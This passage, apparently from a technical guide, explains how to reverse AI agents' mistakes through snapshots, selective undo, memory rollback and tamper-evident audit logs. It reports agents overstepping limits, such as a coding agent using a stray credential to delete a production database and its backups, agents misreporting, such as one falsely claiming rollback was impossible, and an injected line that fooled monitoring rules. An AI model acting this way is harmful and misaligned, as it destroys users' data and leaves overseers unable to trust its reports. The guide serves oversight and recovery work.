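For each change, the proxy sends the copying step, the change and the recording step to the database as a single transaction, so either all three take effect or none does. With separate transactions, a crash could leave the daughter's record deleted with no saved copy.

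To reverse the merge, the proxy works from the bottom of the table to the top. It deletes row 5001, restores the mother's old row and then inserts the daughter's. The order matters if the database doesn't allow two customers to have the same email address. If the proxy tried to insert the daughter's row first, the database would reject it because the mother's row would still have the daughter's address.

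Restoring the mother's old row is safe only if nobody else has changed it. If a colleague has corrected her phone number since the merge, restoring the saved row will erase the correction. Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline compensation avoids this problem by adjusting the current value. Planarian assumes that no other user of the service affects the data the agent can read or change. That may be true of a developer's test database, but not of a customer list that a sales team uses all day. A similar problem arises when several agents work on the same data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's actions may then require coordination with the others.

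### What Planarian costs to run

To measure how much time snapshots and rollbacks add, Planarian's developers replayed recorded runs, took a snapshot after every tool call or database request, and rolled back. They compared the total time with that of the same runs without snapshots. For two of the three sets of tasks, they also tested a conventional method that saves the sandbox's entire memory and all its file changes at each snapshot.

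| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks on a remote database | 3% | Not tested |

Planarian saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, and it does most of the saving while the agent waits for the model. This works less well when an agent sends several requests in a row without calling the model, as happened in some of the database tasks. The extra SQL steps made each database call take 1.3 times as long, but the calls were so short that this added less than 0.3% to the total time.

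These results cover only time and come from small sets of tasks, but they suggest that overhead is no longer a good reason to leave an agent's sandbox without snapshots. Coverage is the harder problem, because someone has to write separate logic for reversing calls to each remote service.

### How often to take a snapshot

Products differ widely in how often they save state. The old Copilot took a snapshot at each prompt, whereas VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* describes a checkpoint at every response from the agent. In Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), users can set the interval, and an example in its instructions uses every third turn.

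A longer interval means losing more good work in a rollback. If the harness takes a snapshot before every $k$-th call, and a mistake is equally likely at any call, restoring the last snapshot before the mistake throws away on average

$$\frac{k-1}{2}$$

good calls that came before it. With a snapshot every 10 calls, that is 4.5 calls. The rollback also discards everything that came after the mistake, and frequent snapshots don't help with that. If the third of the 90 merges is wrong and the manager finds out at the end, she loses the other 87 as well, unless she can reverse the one merge on its own.

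Taking a full snapshot after every step can slow agents down when many share a machine. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that, with 96 sandboxes on one server, these snapshots made one agent's terminal tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Most of the snapshots were unnecessary. Agents spend much of their time reading files and searching, and 70% to 87% of turns changed nothing that a later recovery would need.

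It's hard to tell from a command whether it will change anything. About 60% of the tool calls in one set of recorded runs were shell commands, and one like `python script.py` might delete a thousand files or only print a number. Crab therefore monitors the operating system during each turn, then saves the files, the running programs, both or neither, depending on what changed. Wu, Chang and colleagues checked it against 2,063 hand-labelled turns, and it missed no change that mattered. Its only errors were occasional unneeded snapshots of the files. If a snapshot isn't ready when the model's reply arrives, Crab holds the reply back until it is, so the agent can't take its next step before the last one is saved. Even with a crash and a recovery in every task, the runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes and no snapshots.

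DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues, has a simpler, optional rule. If every part of a command is on a list of read-only commands, DeltaBox doesn't save the programs' memory. After a rollback, it reruns those commands to get back to the same point. This uses less memory but makes the rollback slower.

When an agent makes judgement calls, there is a case for taking a snapshot between one decision and the next. The manager might want one before the merges, another before the archiving and a third before any emails. If she rejects the twelve-month test for inactivity, she can then restore the snapshot taken before the archiving and keep all the merges. This only works if the agent plans the task so that it finishes one kind of work before starting the next.

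### How long to keep the copies

A snapshot is useful to a reviewer only if it still exists when she finds the mistake, and the daughter might not call for six weeks. Few tools seem designed for that delay. LangGraph sets no default limit on how long it keeps its checkpoints, according to *Safe to Resume?*, but those don't include files. Docker's agent deletes old copies that nothing refers to any more. Copilot deletes the saved changes for any turns the user rewinds.

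DeltaBox deletes snapshots that its search can no longer choose. That is sensible for search, but a reviewer may want those snapshots to see what the agent tried and abandoned. Deleting a snapshot may also make later ones useless, because many systems save only the changes since the previous snapshot. DeltaBox keeps any snapshot that another still depends on, and Planarian starts again with a full copy of the programs' memory after a set number of partial ones.

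The manager could reasonably keep a copy of a 1,200-record list for a year, because it would take up little space. Privacy is a stronger reason to delete it. If a customer has asked the firm to erase her data, her records would still be in every old copy.

When there are many snapshots, someone also has to choose which one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically perfect snapshot can still contain bad work. For example, the latest snapshot before the emails went out contains all of the mistaken merges. Choosing the right snapshot requires knowing when the mistake happened, which the snapshots alone don't show.

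### When the agent does the rolling back

In the examples so far, a person decides what to reverse. Much of the recent research instead lets the agent roll back its own work when it gets stuck, so that it can finish the task. The same mechanism can serve both purposes, and Planarian offers its functions to both users and agents. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't.

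In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can undo their own work, using 82 long engineering tasks. When the agent judges that it can't make progress, it picks an earlier point from a list and writes a short note on what it has learned. The system restores the files and the conversation from that point and adds the note. With GPT-5.4, this agent completed 87.8% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for one that kept trying to repair its work without going back.

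In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and make a catalogue of its test files, six of which had been damaged on purpose. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid ones. The agent reverted to the state just before that command, which recovered the damaged files and kept its repairs to the library. It then finished the task.

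Zhuang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the note, the success rate fell to 51.2%. When they restored the conversation but not the files, it fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for agents that never went back. This was probably because the conversation no longer matched the files, a mismatch like the one between the manager's report and database.

An agent can also be wrong about when to go back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's request only starts a review, and a model then decides whether to continue or roll back. The system also schedules its own reviews in case the agent hasn't noticed a problem. If the model chooses to roll back, the system looks for the latest snapshot that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. The system raised average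 success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

Neither system replaces an overseer. In Zhuang and colleagues' main tests, a checking program reported to the agent, after each attempt, the first requirement it had failed. No such program exists for the customer list, so the manager would have to reject the agent's interpretation herself.

Rollback by the agent can also hide actions from the overseer. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, and it removes the abandoned attempt from the conversation. If the agent emailed a customer during that attempt, the email stays sent, but the conversation shows it only if the agent mentioned it in its note. The agent might then send the email again, and a reviewer who reads only the final conversation could miss the first one. The audit log therefore has to be stored where a rollback doesn't change it.

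## When restoring the old state is not enough

Restoring a snapshot can fail to fix an agent's mistake even when the software works as designed. The snapshot may have disappeared along with the data. Restoring it may erase good work that colleagues have done since the mistake, or the mistake may have already reached people outside the firm. The agent may also still have the undone work in its memory and do it again.

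### When the backup disappears with the data

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live production database that those firms depended on. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. Nobody had told it what to do in that case. It found a second credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the second credential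 for managing web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything else. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Railway kept its ordinary backups on the same volume as the data, so those seemed to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

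News reports disagree about whether PocketOS recovered its data. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treated the three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover it. Both companies say the data was restored. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote on Railway's behalf that it had recovered the database and that the customer was running again "with all their data". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. The chief executive confirmed this, counting from when he connected with Crane. PocketOS therefore got its data back after losing more than a day of normal business.

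The data came from disaster backups that Railway kept at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel. Users who deleted something through the panel had 48 hours to cancel, but the agent used an older route that deleted data immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and also delays the deletion of backups.

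Jason Lemkin, whose database Replit's agent deleted in July 2025, also had a usable backup, although the agent had told him a rollback was impossible. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew, in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the agent had made this up and that Replit now has it search the company's documentation before answering. Crane spent a day reconstructing bookings that Railway still had on file. When an agent or a control panel shows that data is gone, it is worth checking with the vendor before accepting the loss.

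In October 2026, a Swedish production company lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and its backup failed. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* relays a newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent with access to the server had deleted the edit. After an investigation, the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The case is therefore weak evidence about agents, but nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but it doesn't contain the editors' choices, so they have to make several hundred days' worth of them again. TV4 has postponed the premiere from November to 2027.

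The warning sign for this kind of failure is a credential that can delete both the data and its backups. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the blogger alexeyondata, describes how a Claude Code agent wiped two and a half years of students' coursework in February 2026, along with every automatic snapshot. Amazon, which hosted the database, restored it in about 24 hours. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that this was possible only because Amazon had kept a hidden copy, and that the blogger now exports backups to separate storage. The sales manager could likewise export her 1,200 records every night to an account the agent has no credentials for.

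### When people have worked on the data since

By the time Railway recovered the database, PocketOS's customers had resumed work using the three-month-old backup. The recovered copy couldn't include any bookings they had entered in the meantime, so someone presumably had to add those to it.

The same thing can happen to the customer list. Suppose the agent merges the daughter's record (102) into her mother's (101) on Monday. On Wednesday a colleague adds a mobile number to the merged record and replaces the email address. On Friday the manager learns that the merge was a mistake.

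| | Before the merge | After the merge | After the colleague's edits | Full rollback gives | Selective undo gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 102 | Daughter's record | Deleted | Deleted | Daughter's record | Daughter's record |
| Mobile number in record 101 | Blank | Blank | New number | Blank | New number |
| Email address in record 101 | Mother's | Daughter's | New address | Mother's | A conflict for a person to settle |

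A full rollback to Monday's snapshot brings back the daughter's record but erases both of the colleague's edits, as well as every order and correction that anyone entered that week. Selective undo reverses the merge alone. For each field, the software needs the value before the agent's change ($b$), the value the agent left ($a$) and the current value ($c$):

- If $a = b$, the agent didn't change the field, so the software keeps $c$.
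- If $a \neq b$ and $c = a$, only the agent has changed the field, so the software restores $b$.
- If $a \neq b$ and $c \neq a$, someone has changed the field since the agent did, and a person has to choose.

The email address falls under the last rule. The colleague might have typed in either woman's address, depending on which one had called, so keeping the newest value could be wrong. The mobile number stays in the mother's record because it doesn't conflict under the rules, but it may be the daughter's. Nothing in the database shows whose number it is, so the manager has to ask her colleague. She also has to check any orders that staff have entered under record 101 since Monday. A good undo tool would therefore show her every later edit to a merged record, including those that don't conflict.

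Before restoring anything, the software should look for the warning sign, a current value that differs from the one the agent left. Checking each field separately is better than checking whole files, which is what GitHub's Copilot does, because an edit to one field then doesn't block the repair of the others. It would also preserve the mobile number, which Planarian's whole-row copies would overwrite.

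*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of undoing changes that agents make to their own harness, such as changing a setting or adding a tool. In each of 300 tasks, the software had to reverse an early change, keep a legitimate later change and alter nothing else.

| Method | Successes when the later change was in a different part of the harness | Successes when it was in the same part |
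|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values the early change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run an undo program written by a model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the design of the test, since restoring everything always wipes out the later change. The 159 is more worrying, because even there the two changes never affected the same item. The later one might, for example, add another entry to a list that the early one had also changed. The undo programs never succeeded where restoring the affected values had failed. The test used a small simulated system with one change at a time, and a busy sales database would probably be harder. The results favour saving exactly what the agent changes, in the smallest pieces the database allows.

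Sometimes the agent's own later work depends on the mistake. If the agent counted the daughter's orders as her mother's when it decided whom to archive, undoing the merge doesn't undo those decisions. *Revisable by Design* proposes that when a user changes their instructions partway through a task, the agent should go back to the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions and continue from there. In the paper's tests, this gave results as good as starting again and threw away about a tenth as much finished work.

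### When the mistake has already left the system

Restoring a database doesn't change what people outside the firm have read, received or paid. It can also make the firm's records inconsistent with theirs. After Crane restored the old backup, the newest PocketOS customers had no account in the database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

In other cases, the firm has nothing to restore. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* mentions that in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website while carrying out test tasks. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's own files could not remove that report from the police's files.

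A firm can still respond with a correction, a notice or compensation. A correction replaces wrong information wherever it went. A notice tells people what happened so that they can protect themselves. Compensation, such as a refund, makes up for a loss. Suppose the agent merged the two records, emailed the mother's address to the daughter, and then paid the daughter's refund to her mother. The manager would send the daughter a corrected email and tell the mother that her address had gone to someone else. The manager would also pay the daughter, then ask the mother to return the money, though the mother might not do so.

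The manager should restore the list before she sends any corrections, because an email based on the merged record would repeat the mistake. It also makes sense to finish the review first, since a customer may otherwise get a correction on Friday that has to be corrected again on Monday.

Other agents can spread a mistake without anyone noticing. If a second agent plans deliveries from the list each night, it may have read the merged record on Tuesday and sent the daughter's parcel to her mother. Its delivery plan will still contain the wrong address after the manager restores the list, so the manager has to pause that agent, find out what it did with the merged record, correct its plan and arrange for someone to collect the parcel.

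Restoring the old state may not be enough if a message or payment went out, or another program read the data, between the mistake and the rollback. The harness could list these events before the manager confirms the rollback, so that she can decide what to do about each one.

Researchers have done little work on this problem. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* surveyed in June 2026, 269 dealt with how agents retrieve stored information and 27 had a rollback mechanism. The 435 include benchmarks and studies of failures, which would have no reason to offer rollback, but the 27 include systems that only restore an agent's memory or unwind a half-finished task. The survey concludes that mechanisms for undoing effects outside the system are even rarer.

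### When the agent remembers what someone undid

During the clean-up, the agent may have saved a note in its long-term memory that customers with the same name and phone number are duplicates. If the manager restores the customer list but leaves that note in place, the agent may merge the same records again next month. She can check for this by searching the agent's notes and plans for anything she has reversed.

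*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory each time the agent adds to it. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo an update. The system searches short descriptions of the saved versions, picks the one that seems to fit, restores it and deletes the later ones. From then on, the agent can read only the restored memory.

Su, Zuo and colleagues tested memory rollback by letting agents read long conversations to the end, rolling back their memory, and asking questions they should answer as if the later parts had never happened. On one set of conversations, three small models scored between 31 and 39 out of 100 after the rollback. They scored between 14 and 21 when they instead had the full history and an instruction to ignore the later parts. Larger models might follow such an instruction better, but removing the information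 is safer than asking a model to disregard it.

Choosing the right version was much harder. The system's first choice was correct in only 20.5% of requests on one dataset and 33.4% on another. Its top five choices included the correct version in 38.9% and 60.2% of requests, respectively. A user should therefore confirm the version before the system restores it, especially since Su and colleagues' system deletes everything the agent learned after that version. This deletion has the same drawback as a full rollback of the customer list.

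*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes a more selective method, which restores the last checkpoint before an unwanted item entered the agent's memory, then replays the later steps without it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes another, also selective, which traces the conclusions and actions that followed from a faulty memory, leaves alone those with independent support and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the answer. This second method keeps the faulty memory for auditors but stops the agent from using it. That would suit the manager, who may later want to know why the agent treated the two women as one person.

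### When the agent makes the repair

Instead of restoring anything herself, the manager could tell the agent that it made a mistake and ask it to put things right. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well agents do this. They had ten models attempt tasks in simulated customer service, office and personal apps. They then picked out 129 moments just after a model had made an error, and saved the state of the apps and the task history at each one. Twelve models took over from these points, with four levels of help, in 5,760 runs altogether.

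A full recovery meant correcting the error, damaging nothing else and completing the task. In cases with a simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, attempted 75 of the 129 cases.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered | All 12 models: corrected the error | All 12 models: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
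| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Some of these errors may have been impossible to repair. Before the test, Dokme, Avsian and Heck had found a working fix for 57 of the 129 and shown that 15 had none, which left 57 unknown. Even in the cases with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered only 54% of the time with a plan. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and most runs began with another model's mistake. The gap between GPT-6.1-sol and the rest also suggests that newer models could do considerably better. For now, the manager would probably do better to say which records to restore, from which copy and in what order, than to say "you merged the wrong people, please fix it".

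Deleted records were especially hard to recover. In the personal apps, models restored a deleted record in only 2 of 60 runs, even with a plan and a known fix. The daughter's record would be such a case.

The agents also gave users little reason to check. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the simulated customer about the error in 74% of its customer service runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. In the personal apps, 84 runs passed the task's own test, but 40 of those left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place. A success message after an attempted repair therefore doesn't show that the agent fixed the original error.

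Agents can also undo someone else's repair. In a separate test, Dokme and colleagues corrected the error themselves and then let the agent continue. It reversed the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. After restoring the daughter's record, the manager should tell the agent what she changed and why, then check the record again after the agent finishes its next job.

### A restore drill

The manager can find most of these problems in advance by practising on a copy of the list. Sah and colleagues tested undo procedures by making a change, undoing it and comparing the result with the original state. They repeated this from many starting states, because a procedure that works in one can fail in another. Of 478 changes that achieved their intended result, 197 failed the test. In a later experiment, raising the number of starting states from 2 to 20 reduced the share of faulty procedures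 that passed from 16.8% to zero, but it also led the test to reject more procedures that worked.

A drill for the customer list could go as follows:

1. Copy the list into a test account with the same settings as the real one, and replace the customers' email addresses with addresses the firm controls.
2. Export every field, to have something to compare with later.
3. Have the agent merge ten pairs of records, archive ten customers, delete one and send one email.
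4. Ask a colleague to add a phone number to one merged record and, in another, to change a field that the agent also changed.
5. Reverse those two merges. The original records should return, the phone number should survive, and the software should report the conflict rather than settle it silently.
6. Ask the harness what has left the system. Its list should include the email.
7. Give the agent the same task again. It should neither repeat the two merges nor alter the restored records.
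8. Using only the agent's credentials for the test account, try to delete the test list and all its backups. Then restore the list from whatever is left and time how long it takes.

Someone who didn't set up the system should run the drill from the written instructions, since Crane and Lemkin both had usable backups they didn't know about. If the last step depends on the vendor's support team, the drill should include contacting them, because the wait may be longer than the restore.

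The manager can then label each of the agent's tools as Dokme and colleagues labelled their errors, by whether a fix has worked, can't exist or remains unknown. The agent should ask before using a tool until a drill has shown that she can undo the tool's effects. She should repeat the drill whenever the vendor changes its product or the agent gets new tools or permissions.

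## Keeping a log that can be trusted

Weeks after the clean-up, a customer may ring the sales manager to ask why the firm has stopped writing to him. She needs the log to find out what the agent did to his record, who allowed it and which snapshot holds the old version. This works only if the log's entries contain the right facts and nobody has altered or omitted any.

### What an entry needs

Take customer 731, whom the agent archived on Monday 5 October as call 112 of its 148. A useful entry for that call could look like this:

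| Field | Entry for call 112 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 10:14:07 UTC, from the harness's clock | When did this happen, and what came before it? |
| Agent | List assistant 1.4, with the exact model version | Which software made the choice? |
| Acting for | The sales manager, through her own account | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Instruction | "Clean up the customer list", with a link to the full message | What had she asked for? |
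| Tool and arguments | `archive_customer`, record 731 | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Approval | None required under the archiving rule, version 2 | Who or what allowed the call? |
| Snapshot | Number 2, taken after the last merge | Which copy has the old record? |
| Result | Success at 10:14:08; status changed from active to archived | What did the call do? |

A decision note can add why the agent considered this customer inactive.

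The model version matters because a vendor may update the model between October and November, and the same instruction may then lead to a different test for inactivity. If the manager finds that one version makes a particular mistake, they can search the log for everything else that version did.

A log entry can be nearly useless if it omits the arguments of the agent's call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data it returned. An auditor can see that the agent did something but can't reconstruct what. The paper also shows that if a rule depends on a field the log omits, no number of other entries can settle whether the agent followed it. If a firm requires a person to approve every email and the log has no approval field, an auditor can't tell from the log whether each email was approved.

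An approval field can also mislead. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented case in which a firm requires a person to approve every outgoing email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows that the user clicked to confirm in the chat window. But the server that issues the firm's permissions has no approval for sending that attachment to that recipient, so the email broke the policy. An approval entry should point to a permission for the exact action, recorded by something other than the agent.

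Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the safety check on a destructive command. A plain text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned that entry alone. They chose both the failures and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in real investigations.

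Agent logs have no agreed format yet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the level of trust. A separate draft at the IETF, which develops many Internet standards, argues that a log must link what the user intended, how authority passed to the agent, what it was allowed to do and what it ran. Both are drafts, so a firm that uses agents from several vendors may have to reconcile their logs itself.

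### What existing records leave out

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined recorded runs from three collections that researchers use to test agents' safety. They found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of the 483 in STAC and 2 of the 571 in R-Judge. The collections had the order of the calls but no real timestamps, and no record of whether a call was reversible.

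Kekatos and colleagues then applied five general rules to these records, such as one against deleting anything without prior approval. Because AgentDojo contained no approvals, the rules flagged every action of a risky kind. In runs with one model, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but 29.3% of the harmless runs.

These are recordings of tests, and firms' own logs may be better or worse. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start, so they cannot approve anything later. In another test, τ-bench, agents must ask customers before changing their bookings or orders, and 52.5% of its 1,980 runs contained explicit permission before the change. The missing timestamps are harder to excuse. Kekatos and colleagues recommend twelve fields for each entry, including the time, the approval and the state before and after, and point out that all twelve are available to the harness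 when it calls a tool. In November, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cited these gaps and proposed a record format that fills them.

### Logging the intention first

The harness has to log call 112 in two entries because the result doesn't exist until the call has finished. It logs everything except the result before the call, then adds the result in a second entry with the same call number.

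When the harness logs an intended action before taking it, a crash partway through leaves an intention without a result, which someone can investigate. If the harness wrote the whole entry afterwards, a crash between the action and the entry could leave a customer archived, or an email sent, with no trace in the log. Databases use write-ahead logs for the same reason. The log can still be incomplete, because acting and recording the result remain two separate operations, as *L3M* (2026), a description of another agent harness, acknowledges.

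LogAct, the system that Balakrishnan and colleagues built at Meta, organises the whole agent around this order. Its components share one log, and each starts work when it reads a certain kind of entry. The archiving of customer 731 would go as follows:

1. **Propose.** The *driver* sends the conversation to the model, logs the reply and adds an intention to archive record 731.
2. **Vote.** One or more *voters* read the intention and log whether they would allow it. A voter can be a fixed rule or a second model that compares the action with the user's request.
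3. **Commit or abort.** The *decider* reads the votes, applies the current policy on how many it needs and from whom, and logs a commit or an abort.
4. **Execute.** If the decider has logged a commit, the *executor* archives the record. After an abort, nothing runs.
5. **Record the result.** The executor logs what happened, and the driver passes this to the model, which proposes the next action.

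A commit doesn't prove that anyone checked the action. LogAct can be set to commit every intention without waiting for votes. Balakrishnan and colleagues published a sample log in which all five commits were made this way. A reviewer therefore needs to know which policy applied at the time of a commit, and LogAct records policy changes in the same log.

The voters can stop most attacks when someone turns them on. In a test with an older model, attacks hidden in the data that the agent read succeeded 48.2% of the time without voters. A rule-based voter cut this to 1.4%, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed only 49.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 81.4%. Adding a second voter, a model that could overrule the refusals, raised completion to 78.4% without letting more attacks through. Balakrishnan and colleagues derived the rules from earlier runs of the same test,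 so the rules would probably miss more attacks elsewhere.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, also separates proposing from deciding. In one example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, but each sees only its own accounts. They spend $45,000 and $60,000 at the same moment, exceeding the budget by $5,000. In Sterling's design, the agents instead send proposals to a single "meta-agent" that can see the whole budget. Only the meta-agent writes to the log, and it records each refusal as a separate entry that includes the rule the proposal would have broken.

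Refused actions are worth keeping in the log. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. A reviewer who can't see the first attempt can't judge whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the check.

### When an intention has no result

An investigator can infer a good deal from the last entry that LogAct wrote for an action:

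| Last entry | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| Intention or vote | Nobody had decided yet, so the action didn't run |
| Abort | The decider refused, so the action didn't run |
| Commit | The action ran fully, partly or not at all |
| Result reporting an error | The action failed, or it worked and the reply got lost |
| Result reporting success | The tool did what the agent asked, which may not be what the user wanted |

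A commit with no result needs the most care, because a call that never started can look the same in the log as one that finished before the crash. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions from building a harness, recommends treating the outcome of such a call as unknown and checking before repeating it.

The investigator has to look at whatever the call was meant to change. If record 731 is still active, the archiving probably didn't happen, and the agent can safely try again because archiving a customer twice has the same effect as archiving once. Before the agent retries an email, the investigator would check the mail server's records, since repeating the call might send a second copy.

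LogAct narrows the search by allowing only one unfinished intention at a time. When the executor restarts after a crash, it logs the restart and doesn't repeat the interrupted action. The model then proposes ways to inspect the damage, and the voters review these proposals as they would any other action.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on a job that computed a checksum (a short code for detecting changes) for each of 2,000 folders. They stopped the agent when it ran past a time limit and had a second agent read its log. The second agent found the unfinished intention, counted 1,184 completed folders in the output file and processed the remaining 816. This was an easy case, because the output file showed how far the first agent had got and repeating a checksum does no harm. A half-finished batch of payments would be much harder to recover from.

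The second agent processed all 816 folders with one program, so the log shows one intention and one result. If the manager's agent had archived its 50 customers with a single script, her log would have just as little detail. The harness should save the text of any script the agent runs and query the database for the rows that changed.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The harness should write the log because a model can give a false account of its own work, as Replit's agent did when it told its user that a rollback was impossible. Shah and Kathrotia's design allows for a model that misreports what it read or why it acted, so their harness writes every record itself and keeps it in a separate store that the agent can't modify.

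LogAct also limits what each of its components can write to the log. The executor, which runs code that the model wrote, can add results but not votes or commits. If that code took over the executor, it could log false results, and if it could also replace the voters, it could approve its own actions. Running the voters and the decider under separate identities prevents the code from approving its own actions, but not from logging false results. To catch false results, someone has to compare the log with the customer list itself.

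A separate store also protects the log from rollbacks, which often remove part of the agent's conversation. The harness should keep the earlier entries and record the rollback as a new one, much as Gray's bookkeeper corrects an error without erasing it.

The record of which approvals the agent has used must also remain after a rollback. Suppose the manager approves one email, the agent sends it, and the harness then rolls the agent back to a point before it was sent. If the rollback erases the record that the approval was used, the agent can use the approval to send the email again. Shah and Kathrotia's harness counts how often the agent has used each approval and keeps that count outside the conversation.

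Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs and planted a fault in half of them. Some faults were reused approvals. Others occurred when the harness summarized a long conversation and lost one of the user's conditions. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. The full records, which also cover summaries, memory and rollbacks, revealed 98.3%, and neither log raised a false alarm on the clean runs. The 98.3% is probably optimistic, because they planted the kinds of fault they had designed the records to catch. The 16.7% is still a useful warning against relying on tool calls alone. If the manager had told the agent to leave the Danish customers alone and a summary dropped that sentence, a log of tool calls would show Danish customers being archived but not why the agent ignored her.

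### Hash chains

Even if the agent can't access the log, an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can still edit it. A *hash chain* makes the log *tamper-evident*, meaning people can detect later changes, though the chain doesn't prevent them.

The chain relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a digest. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different digest, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls and logs agents' tool calls, the digest of entry $i$ is

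$$d_i = H(d_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $e_i$ is the content of the entry and $\|$ means joining the pieces together. Each digest thus depends on the one before. Here is a log with three entries and made-up digests of four characters (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Content | Digest of the previous entry | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merged record 102 into 101 | 0000 | a41f |
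| 2 | Archived record 731 | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Emailed customer 88 | 7c09 | e2b6 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to say that the agent archived record 713. The digest of the new text is 51d8, which doesn't match the 7c09 stored with the entry. The forger can replace the stored digest with 51d8, but entry 3 still contains 7c09 as entry 2's digest, so the chain breaks there. To repair it, the forger has to put the new digest in entry 3, recalculate entry 3's own digest, and do the same for every later entry.

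### What a chain can't show

A chain can't show that the entries are true. If the executor logs a success that never happened, the false entry fits into the chain as well as a true one would. Outsiders can also plant false information without access to the log, because the harness copies text from web pages and emails into it. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flagged bank transfers to anyone who hadn't appeared in earlier account data. When they added one line, formatted like an account record, to the text the agent read, the rule missed 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. A similar rule for emails missed 99%. The trick stopped working when they changed the rules to trust only answers to lookups the agent actually made. A log can support such a rule only if it links every result to the call that produced it.

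A chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If the harness never logs an email, the entries before and after it still link correctly. Zhao treats completeness separately from integrity because no field in a log can reveal an unlogged event.

Cutting off the end of the log leaves no break either, since entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Checking the chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but not the edit or the deletion at the end of the log.

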